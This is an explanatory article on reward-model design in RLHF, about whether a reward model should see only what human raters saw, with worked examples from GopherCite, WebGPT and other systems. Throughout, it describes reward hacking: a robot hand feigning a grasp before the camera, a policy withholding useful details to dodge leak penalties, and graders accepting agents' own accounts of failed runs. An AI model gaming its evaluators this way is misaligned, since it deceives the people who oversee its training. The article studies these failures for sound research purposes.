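# Restricting a reward model's view to what human raters see

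## What the policy, the raters and the reward model each see

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would judge the output of another model, called the policy. Developers train the reward model on human comparisons, then use its scores to improve the policy. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

In a plain chat, the policy, the people who compare its answers (the raters) and the reward model all work from the same short text. When the policy reads a long document, searches the web or runs tools, the raters usually see only a small part of its input, and the developer has to decide how much of the rest to give the reward model. Restricting the reward model's view means giving it only what the raters saw. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach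 in GopherCite, DeepMind's system for answering questions with quotations from web pages. The restriction was meant to keep "parity of interface" between people and the reward model.

### The training loop

The loop starts from a policy that can already follow instructions, usually because its developers fine-tuned it on good example answers. The policy writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater reads a pair of them and marks the better one. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their running example is a question about who South Africa's president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

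Thousands of such choices make up the reward model's training set. The usual recipe takes a pretrained language model, removes its last layer and substitutes one that outputs a single number. That number is the score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. Training then adjusts the weights until the scores reproduce the raters' choices as well as they can under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

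P(rater prefers A to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. If the reward model scored the Zuma answer at 1 and the Ramaphosa answer at 3, it would predict an 88% chance that a rater picks Ramaphosa. Adding ten to both scores would leave the prediction unchanged, so a score means little by itself and is mainly useful for ranking answers to the same prompt. During training, the loss for each pair is −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). It is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher than the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher.

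One use of the finished reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most recipes subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better.

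Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights. The policy samples n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. On a filtered set of factual questions, Menick and colleagues found that raters judged 50.4% of GopherCite's first answers both plausible and supported by their quotations when the policy had been trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Returning the highest-scoring of 64 answers raised that to 80.0%.

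With either method, no rater looks at the new answers before the score takes effect. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and optimization can raise it without achieving what they want, a problem called reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy reward that training maximizes. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where an authoritative tone or tidy formatting may be enough for a high score. The proxy reward keeps rising while the true objective falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

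*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting "omissions or artifacts". An omission may be a quality that nobody scored or text that never reached the scorer.

### One answer, three views

The formula above uses a single symbol x for the prompt, but in GopherCite the policy, the raters and the reward model did not all see the same one. The policy, a model with 280 billion parameters, received the question together with up to 4,096 tokens (very roughly 3,000 words) of web text found through Google Search. It then wrote a short claim, the title of a page and a passage copied word for word from that page. For a question about the Scooby-Doo series, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", the title was "Scooby-Doo", and the passage was one sentence listing the characters, including a "talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

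| Text | Policy | Rater | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | reads it | sees it | receives it |
| Web text around the quoted passage | reads it | does not see it | does not receive it |
| Claim | writes it | sees it | receives it |
| Page title | names it | sees it | receives it |
| Quoted passage | copies it | sees it | receives it |

Each column shows a view, which is the exact text or images available for one decision. The web text around the quotation is hidden context, meaning the policy had it but the evaluator's view doesn't include it. The rater and the reward model have a matched view because their columns have the same contents.

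Hidden context cannot affect the score, because it is not an input to r. Suppose two pages with the same title contain the same sentence, and one of them retracts it a paragraph later. An answer that quotes the sentence gets the same score whichever page the quote came from. Wang and colleagues treat this as a general property of reward signals, which compress many behaviours into one number. They list restricted context windows among the causes.

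Raters and the reward model still differ when they are shown the same material. Raters bring knowledge that is not on the screen, and Menick and colleagues told theirs to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false. The reward model has its own background knowledge from pretraining. Raters also see two answers side by side, where one answer can reveal what the other left out, while a standard reward model scores each answer separately.

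### Less than the raters, the same, or more

Published systems include reward models that receive less than the raters saw, the same, and more.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives its reward models less information than the human raters had. It trains a small policy to propose research ideas that suit one particular researcher's taste. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, with the research request, the relevant literature and several candidate ideas on the screen. The reward models that learned from those ratings received only the request and the idea. On validation requests, they put about 77% and 80% of idea pairs in the order the researcher had chosen. It's hard to say how the missing literature affected their accuracy. The project also included reward models that received a literature review, but those learned from ratings by language models, so a comparison can't separate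 the effect of the literature from the effect of changing the rater. A separate language model does read each new idea alongside the review, and it subtracts points if, for example, the idea misrepresents earlier work or merely repackages it.

GopherCite matches the reward model's view to the raters' by withholding the document from the reward model. A developer could also match them by showing the raters more. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see the query, the candidate answers, the retrieved notes and the policy's analysis of what the user wants. The stated aim is to ground their judgements in accurate information instead of intuition.

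*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that receives more information than the raters did. The project is about agents that send messages on a user's behalf without giving away private details. In each test case, the agent has a log of 3 to 14 tool calls and a memory of 5 to 10 facts about the user. Raters saw a short story describing the situation, the user's instruction and two candidate final actions, but not the log or the memory. The reward model's input included both.

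Even here "more" is only roughly right, because each side had something the other lacked. The scoring models received the task as the instruction, the log and the memory, without the story. Yet the story could be quite informative. In one example it states outright that certain information must not reach a school's administration.

Raters also had to mark whether an action left out relevant information, but without the log they relied largely on what the other action contained. If both actions left out the same fact, a rater had little chance of noticing. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.56 for leaks of private information and only 0.12 for omissions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low figure mostly to how rarely raters marked omissions, since they did so for only 16.5% of actions and uncorrected agreement was similar on both questions,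 at 78% and 76%. That explanation is statistically plausible, but two raters may also agree that nothing is missing because neither could see what was available.

### Trained reward models and prompted graders

Many systems now get their scores from a grader, a language model that follows written instructions or a rubric and needs no training on rater labels. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, reprints an early prompt for such a grader, with instructions to judge two answers impartially, consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, ignore length, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie.

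A trained reward model is accurate when it predicts what raters decided after looking at a particular view. Text outside that view was not part of the evidence for their decisions, which is the case for leaving it out of the model's input. A grader working from a rubric alone has no raters' view to match, so the natural test is whether it can see the evidence it is instructed to check. For example, the grader in *ParaAgent* (2026), a system that trains agents to use tools, has to decide whether tool results support the claims in an answer. It therefore receives the user's task, the tool results visible in the log and the final answer. An answer with unsupported claims can earn no positive answer reward.

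Some designs fall in between. Tamber and colleagues also built a grader whose prompt contains the raters' labels and written explanations for two earlier actions in the same scenario. They trained some policies against this grader and others against their trained reward model, then measured how often the policies' actions were clean, meaning that they neither leaked private details nor omitted useful ones. For one model with 4 billion parameters, the share of clean actions rose from 19.1% before training to 26.1% with the trained reward model and to 32.6% with the grader.

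This was not a clean comparison of training and prompting, because the reward model wasn't trained on the written explanations or on the omission labels, which the researchers considered too sparse. That choice affected the results. Under the trained reward model, the same policy's leaks fell from 56.1% to 27.8% of actions, but its omissions rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. The policy had learned to protect privacy partly by withholding more, a mild form of reward hacking that was possible because the reward barely measured omissions.

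A grader's view needs as much thought as a reward model's, because showing a grader more evidence does not guarantee that it will use it. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders of agents that operate computers. Human annotators had read every screenshot, thought and action in each run. By default, the graders received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Removing that text changed 22.7% of their verdicts, whereas changing which screenshots they received changed only 5 to 7%. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen moved each grader's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. The graders relied on the agent's own account of its work, and they wrongly accepted failed runs about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones.

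This matters more now that policies work as agents, because their logs can run to a hundred steps, and Sun and colleagues needed roughly 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 runs in full. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models on long tool-using runs, calls for evaluators to check the intermediate steps as well as the final outcome, but those steps are the first thing cut when raters see only an excerpt.

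## Deciding whether to match the raters' view

Showing a reward model the rest of the document or log generally won't reduce its mistakes if it learns from raters' labels, because those labels reflect only what the raters saw.

### Why the extra text does not help to predict the label

Write c for the full context of one decision: the question, everything the policy read, and the answer it gave. Write v(c) for the part that appears on the rater's screen. The rater reads v(c) and either approves or rejects the answer. Raters have different tastes and make slips, so the same screen can get different labels. But if nothing outside v(c) influences them, then

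P(approve | c) = P(approve | v(c))

Given what the rater sees on screen, the rest of the context adds no information about the label, a property called conditional independence. For example, if raters see only the quote, not the rest of the page, and 80% of them approve an answer, 80% will also approve it when the same quote comes from a page that later retracts it.

Suppose we train a reward model on such labels. If the true approval rate for some context is p and the model predicts q, its expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough network, a reward model that receives all of c will therefore predict P(approve | c), and a matched reward model will predict P(approve | v(c)). These probabilities are equal, so the full-context model learns to ignore the extra text, which does not improve its predictions. The same argument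 applies when raters compare two answers.

A long document has thousands of incidental features, such as its length, its web domain or the presence of a table, and in a finite dataset many of them will look like signs of a good answer by chance. For example, if raters approve 80% of answers whatever the source, and ten labelled answers happen to come from pages with a table, the chance that raters approved all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reward model matched to the raters' view can't pick up these coincidences because it never receives the features, but it can still pick up accidental patterns in the text it does receive.

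This kind of coincidence does the most harm when the policy controls the feature. For example, a policy that chooses which page to quote can learn to choose pages with tables. If the user supplied the document, the policy can't make that choice, though it can still adapt its answer to the document's contents.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of irrelevant inputs on reward models in simulated robotics. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The preference labels came from a formula that used only the distance to the target and the size of the arm's movements, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. After training on 52,326 comparisons, it predicted 96.6% of held-out labels correctly. Yet the policy trained on its scores reached the target in only 10% of attempts,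 against 83% for a policy trained on the true formula. The arm had learned to fold up and spin, because high speed went with slightly higher reward in the training data and reinforcement learning exploited that weak correlation far outside the range of the data. Performance improved as the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs.

These were small networks without pretraining, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. Removing irrelevant inputs did little in another task, where a robot feeds a patient, because the misleading correlation involved a relevant input. Still, the arm experiment shows why the unlimited-data argument is only partly reassuring. Even in theory, the two reward models agree only on the kinds of context that appear in training, and optimization moves the policy into other kinds.

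### A worked example with 100 answers

In an invented example, a policy answers 100 questions, each with a quote from a long document. Raters see the question, the answer and the quote. They reject 20 answers that are plainly bad and approve the other 80. Of those 80, 60 are sound and 20 rest on quotes that the rest of the document contradicts.

We can compare a matched reward model, a full-context reward model trained on the same labels, and a grader that reads the whole document and judges for itself, assuming each does its job perfectly.

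| | Raters | Matched reward model | Full-context reward model | Grader reading the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sound answers | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 20 answers with contradicted quotes | approve | approve | approve | reject |
| 20 plainly bad answers | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Verdicts that agree with the raters | – | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

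The full-context reward model approves the answers even though its input includes the contradictions, because raters approved such answers in its training data. Early in training, it may give some of these answers low scores, since a pretrained language model can often recognize a contradiction. But training treats a low score as an error whenever raters approved the answer, and more labels remove the tendency more thoroughly.

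The grader is right about all 100 answers and disagrees with the raters on 20. It is the best evaluator here, but nobody could tell this from the raters' labels. A faulty grader that approved the 20 contradicted answers and rejected 20 of the sound ones would also agree with the raters on 80 answers, even though only 60 of its verdicts would be correct. To tell the two graders apart, people who have read the documents would have to judge at least a sample of the answers.

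One consideration is that a matched reward model can't do better than its raters at catching contradictions outside the quote. A grader can, but its error rate is unknown, so someone has to check that it does.

### What matching buys, and the objections

One benefit of matching is that held-out labels directly test what the reward model was trained to do, which is to predict raters' verdicts on a given screen. They are a weaker test of a full-context reward model. Its accuracy is an average over whatever hidden text the test set happens to contain, and a rater who looks into an odd score can't see the text that may have caused it.

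But a good result on held-out labels doesn't guarantee a good policy, as the spinning arm shows. It may not even guarantee good selection from a fixed set of answers. Comparisons within a prompt leave an arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores for that prompt, so they can't show whether scores are comparable across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained some reward models only on the differences between answers to the same prompt, and others on each prompt's average rating as well. At 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only models ordered 76.1% of within-prompt pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the others. But when each model was used to select the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts, the differences-only models chose answers that people had rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Matching the raters' view does not fix this problem,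 but a full view may make it worse, because the constant can then vary with documents that the raters never saw.

Collecting new labels as the policy changes helps with the other gap, between the training data and what the policy later does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. New labels correct such errors only where raters can see them.

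Matching is also meant to keep unchecked judgement out of the reward. A reward model that receives only what the raters saw has less opportunity to apply standards that no person has reviewed. But it does not bring the same knowledge to that text as the raters do. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They had the reward models score every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, then repeated this with many similar prompts. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based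 model scored "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

One-word answers to grand questions are far from ordinary use, and typical preference data probably contains little that shows how to score them. This gap also makes the result relevant, because a reward model relies on its pretraining where labels give little guidance, and restricting its input does not stop this.

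Raters also use their own knowledge, as the instructions for GopherCite's raters required, and this weakens the conditional-independence argument. If a rater knows of a correction that also appears in the unseen part of the document, that part helps predict the label, and a full-context reward model could learn something real from it. The equation holds exactly only if the raters' private knowledge is unrelated to the hidden text given the visible text. Specialists who know the source material will break this assumption far more often than contractors new to the subject.

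Matching the views gives the reward model and the raters the same evidence, but they can still differ in time, attention and ability. Contractors in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to answer a typical query. A reward model processes every word of its input, including a qualification that a hurried rater skipped. If raters usually miss such qualifications, the model learns to give them little weight. More time does not always help raters. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a person may have a complete mathematical proof on the screen and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

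Restricting the reward model's view also shortens its inputs, which saves computation. If each of 64 candidate answers came with 4,096 tokens of source text, a reward model that saw the full context would have to process about 262,000 extra tokens to choose one answer. But when all the candidates draw on the same document, a system can process it once and reuse the result. The saving is then much smaller, and it would be a poor reason to hide evidence that matters.

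Finally, matching the raters' view ties the score to what users see. If users will see only an answer and a quote, the raters' reaction to that screen predicts the users' first reaction reasonably well. It is less reliable for predicting whether the answer will serve them. Someone who takes medical advice based on a misleading quote suffers the consequences even if the paragraph contradicting it was never on the screen. Users may also open the source or already know it well, and when an agent sends a message or changes a file, the people affected may never see the screen. This benefit is strongest for qualities such as clarity and tone, where the reader's impression is most of what matters.

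### When the reward model receives less than the raters

Withholding text from the reward model is sometimes right, but withholding more isn't always safer. If the model's input leaves out something that influenced the raters, their labels appear to contradict each other, and the model has to average over differences that its input doesn't account for.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what kind of average this produces. They use "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as a document on the rater's screen, the rater's income, or the instructions the rater was following. "Unobserved variable" is a clearer name for it here, because the usage above is almost the reverse, with "hidden context" meaning information that the policy had and the evaluator lacks.

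In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on applying to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 points. On average, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But the comparisons don't record how much each person cares, and 80% of them favour leaving the grant out, so the reward model learns to score the omission higher.

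The general result concerns a voting rule called the Borda count. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b, and let A be the set of possible answers. The Borda count of a is

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b)

which is the average share of raters who prefer a across all the possible opponents. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts.

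This ranking can differ from a majority vote as well as from average value. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. Answer B loses to A but beats C by 100 to 0, so it wins an average of 70% of its comparisons, compared with 60% for A. The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C, it would have ranked A first. When an unobserved variable divides the raters, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included.

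Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In theory, then, hiding an input that affected the raters is harder to correct than including one that never did, because enough data can teach a reward model to ignore the extra input but cannot replace the missing one.

The same researchers found a practical case in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves does not receive the instruction that applied to each pair. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The models scored the harmful response higher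 52.4% of the time after training on the helpfulness labels alone, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness labels alone, and 25.1% after training on both. However, the model trained only on harmlessness labels did no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers.

Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that some unobserved variable may matter. Ranking answers by the low end of their ranges lowered the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. If the missing variable was recorded, as the instruction was here, it seems simpler to include it in the reward model's input, but often nobody recorded it.

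Tien and colleagues removed a relevant input from the reward model in their feeding task. When the reward model had every relevant input, the trained robot fed the patient in 97.3% of attempts. When it lacked information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same restricted observations succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the robot could do the task without the missing information, and the failure came from the learned reward.

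### Supplying the missing context

Context-aware preference models take the missing information as an explicit input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate the task into working out which context applies and judging the answers in that context. Let Δ_z be the true difference in value between two answers in context z, and let Δ̂_z be the model's estimate of it. If the model wrongly assumes context w, then

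|Δ_z − Δ̂_w| ≤ |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + |Δ̂_z − Δ̂_w|

The total error is at most the error the model would make with the right context, plus the change in its estimate from assuming the wrong context. Stating the context removes the error from guessing it, but the model can still judge poorly with the right context.

To measure how well models use context, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to build a dataset in which the context decides every preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay is better if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other is better if it is economic impact. Without the criterion, no model could do much better than guess. Adding it raised the accuracy of a reward model with 7 billion parameters from 51.0% to 86.7%, and further training on similar examples raised it to 98.5%. When GPT-4 Turbo was prompted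 to act as a grader, adding the criterion raised its accuracy from 50.2% to 90.1%.

The argument against extra text applies only to models trained on rater labels, so the grader's improvement doesn't contradict it. But the gain depends on whether the context is relevant to the verdict. On another dataset, where the better answer was usually clear without context, GPT-4 Turbo improved only from 85.4% to 86.0%. The context in these tests was also a short statement of what the user wanted, which is much easier to use than a contradiction buried in a long document.

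### Context that has little effect on the score

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether models would follow a context that contradicted their usual standards. They added an instruction to rate poor answers above good ones, so a model that obeyed it should have agreed with the original preferences well under half the time. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with those preferences 30.9% of the time. Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters still agreed 86.5% of the time, as if the instruction were not there. Both are older models, and the gap suggests that models differ a good deal in how much they neglect context.

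Trained reward models show similar behaviour. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one on HH-RLHF and then deleted more and more of each conversation before the final answer. With 90% of the conversation gone, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.5%. In several cases the paper also edited the conversation so that a good answer no longer fitted it, and the model still gave the answer a high score.

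The deletion result is less dramatic than it sounds because the researchers deleted text from the beginning, and their analysis found that the most relevant text tends to come at the end. The remaining 10% may often have included the user's last question. When they deleted 97%, accuracy dropped to 61.8%. The edited conversations are more direct evidence of neglect, though there were few of them.

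For reasoning problems, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the whole question generally changed reward scores less than deleting parts of the solution. This may be partly because a worked solution often reveals the question. The result is still worrying for a reward model meant to check whether a solution answers the question asked.

The case for either design is weaker if the reward model neglects part of its input. A full-context reward model may receive the whole document but score the answer mostly on how it reads. A matched reward model may neglect the question, even though the raters read it. Dou and colleagues had some success correcting this by using a language model to find the relevant parts of each conversation and adding a training term that rewards attention to them. In a summarization test, the policy trained with their reward model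 won 62% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model, and lost 29%.

Developers can run a version of these tests on their own reward models. If replacing the source document with an unrelated one barely changes the scores, the model isn't checking answers against the document. If the scores do change, developers still have to find out whether they change for good reasons, and they can't do that using labels from raters who never saw the document.

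### The robot hand that appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a failure that shows how the raters' view can differ from the reward model's input. A robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged it from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI's researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

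The original sources do not establish that this was a failure of a matched view, in which the same video fooled both the raters and the reward model. OpenAI did not report what the hand's reward model received, and Christiano and colleagues, who published the method in detail, did not describe the hand experiment. In their general setup, the reward model takes the agent's observations and actions. For Atari games, these observations were the same small images that the policy received. For simulated robots, the reward model was a small network that took numerical features. The code for a jumping robot in OpenAI's post also reads height and velocities from a list of numbers.

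If the hand followed the usual robotics setup, its reward model received numerical data and no video. The model would then have had more precise information about the scene than the raters did, quite possibly including the positions of the hand and the object. This is an inference from neighbouring experiments, and the hand may have been an exception.

The failure makes sense whether the reward model received the video or exact positions. From the video, it would learn that images of an apparent grasp earn approval. With exact positions, it could distinguish a real grasp from a hand hovering in front of the object, but it would learn to score both highly because the raters had approved both. It could even learn which positions look like a grasp from the camera's angle. The white lines could correct the labels because they changed what the raters were able to judge, while giving the reward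 model more input would have left the labels as they were.

Christiano and colleagues recognized a related mismatch in their robotics benchmarks. The standard reward functions penalized large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. Human supervisors can't see torques directly, so the researchers removed the penalty from the reward functions they used to measure success. This made sense for comparing training methods, but it would make less sense for a real robot whose motors can burn out.

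Lang and Forré use the robot hand example to argue for another way of using the extra information. They attribute a rater's approval to what the rater believed the robot did, rather than to what it actually did. In their model, a behaviour has features of various strengths, and its true value is the sum of each feature's strength times its worth. The rater's feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths the rater believes the features have.

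For the hand, suppose the only feature is "the object is in the grip". Its actual strength is 0, but the rater believes it is 1 and gives the clip 1 point. Ordinary reward learning would attach that point to the hovering hand. If the rater's belief is known, the feedback equation is 1 = 1 × worth, so a grip is worth 1 point. The hovering hand then scores 0 × 1 = 0, and a real grasp scores 1 × 1 = 1. The full context is useful here, even though the label came from a partial view, because information beyond the label shows how the rater went wrong.

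The method depends on knowing what raters believe. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues represented these beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened. Even if those beliefs were known perfectly, feedback from raters who always believe that two features occur together couldn't reveal what each is worth separately. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models might help approximate human beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

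## Question answering with retrieved sources

A policy that searches the web may read thousands of words before it answers a question, and no rater can check all of them. Two early systems, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), had the policy quote passages to support its answer, and raters and the reward model judged the answer by those passages. This makes checking much faster, but it lets the policy choose which evidence they see. Newer search agents mostly learn from reference answers instead of raters' judgments. Their developers limit what the scorer sees mainly to stop agents from raising their scores through wording alone.

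### GopherCite's single quote

Menick and colleagues had the policy provide quotes instead of links because raters can judge a short passage faster than a whole page. The software could restrict the policy to text from the source document while it wrote a quote. This guaranteed that the quote was genuine, but raters still had to decide what it showed.

Raters saw two answers side by side and judged whether each was plausible and supported. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply to the question in conversation. It was supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true, without any further information. An answer could pass one test and fail the other. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quote supported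 this, but it was not a plausible reply to the question.

Raters then chose the better answer. The researchers used training data only from raters who matched the researchers' own choices on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters preferred and, as a side task, whether they judged an answer both plausible and supported.

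The full documents were withheld from the reward model to keep "parity of interface", but the paper doesn't test whether this helped. Its ablations vary the size of the policy and the number of candidate answers, and none includes a reward model that receives the full documents.

Each of GopherCite's candidate answers drew on one of the top search results. When the reward model picked the best candidate, it was in effect also choosing between web pages, and it received only a title and a quote from each page.

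Raters approved 80% of GopherCite's best-of-64 answers to 115 factual questions, compared with 83.5% of reference answers with evidence that people had selected. On 121 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, raters judged 67% of the best system's answers plausible and supported. Because there were so few questions, these figures have margins of error of about six or seven points either way at 90% confidence.

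The system could also decline to answer when the highest reward score fell below a threshold. When it answered only 70% of the questions, raters approved more than 90% of the factual answers and more than 80% of the ELI5 answers. The reward model evidently predicted raters' approval fairly well.

A check in the same evaluation suggests that raters did use the quotes. When the researchers paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, only 3.5% of the pairs passed. When they used the article's first sentence instead, 19.1% passed.

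However, the raters who produced the 80% figure had the same narrow view as those who produced the training data. The figure therefore measures how often people found the quote convincing, not how often it represented its source fairly. Menick and colleagues acknowledge this problem, pointing out that a study can look like good evidence to someone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it.

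Some true claims also need more support than a single quote can give. One of the paper's examples is "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to establish. Rewarding quotable support gives the policy an incentive to favor claims that a source already states in one sentence.

### Supported but false

This preference can lead to false answers, as GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters saw each answer without its quote, next to the dataset's own correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4% truthful.

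The original Gopher model, which cited no sources, scored 31.0% for truthfulness. It beat GopherCite because it gave more noncommittal answers, which this test counts as truthful. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher, so learning to cite sources brought no real gain.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that firemen burn them and quoted a passage about the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers plausible and supported. Showing more of each source would probably not have helped, since the Red Bull quote already identifies the phrase as a slogan and the other quote came with the novel's title. The raters' comments suggest they knew these claims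 weren't literally true. Their instructions told them to reject answers they knew to be false, but Menick and colleagues say the training data did not deal with such edge cases.

The required format made the problem worse. GopherCite needed a page stating that Red Bull does not give you wings before it could say so, and hardly anyone would bother to write one. It could do better when people had written corrections. For example, it correctly answered that humans use all of their brain, quoting an article that debunks the 10% myth.

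The quality of the sources also matters. Reading the rest of a page can reveal a retraction, but finding out that the page itself is wrong requires other sources or prior knowledge. GopherCite used whatever Google Search returned without further checking its reliability.

### WebGPT's references

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to use a simple text browser. At each step the policy issued a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting from the current page. The software saved each quote with the page's title and web domain. The policy had no memory of earlier steps except a short written summary.

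When browsing ended, WebGPT's policy received a new prompt containing only the question and the saved quotes, and it wrote its answer from these. It used nearly the same evidence as the raters did. The full pages it had visited, which the raters did not see, could affect the answer only through the choice of quotes. GopherCite's policy, in contrast, wrote its claim with the surrounding web text in its input.

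The reward model took the question and the answer with its references, but not the browsing history. Contractors made about 21,500 comparisons, each taking around ten minutes. The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of these and kept the rest for evaluation. Contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well they supported each claim, though most of these steps were usually optional. Contractors did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge.

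For training, Nakano and colleagues used only the final verdict on which answer was better. They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

The best system had 175 billion parameters and picked the best of 64 answers. Raters preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

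Raters saw different material in the two comparisons. When comparing the model's answers with those of human demonstrators, they saw the references and followed the same procedure as in training, so any systematic errors in the training labels could also affect the 56%. For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers removed the references, hired new contractors and told them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. The 69% is therefore a more independent measure of the answers, but it doesn't measure whether the references were a fair selection.

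On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT beat the GPT-3 models it was built on by both measures. Nakano and colleagues believe this is because the system had an incentive to prefer reliable sources, through Bing's filtering and the instructions to raters. The higher scores fit the idea that what raters are asked to check matters as well as how much text they see. They don't show that WebGPT's view was better than GopherCite's, since the projects used different base models and evaluation procedures.

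### What WebGPT's researchers measured and what they argued

Nakano and colleagues argue that references make raters' labels more accurate, because judging whether sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true. They also argue that references improve agreement between raters by giving them a clearer procedure to follow.

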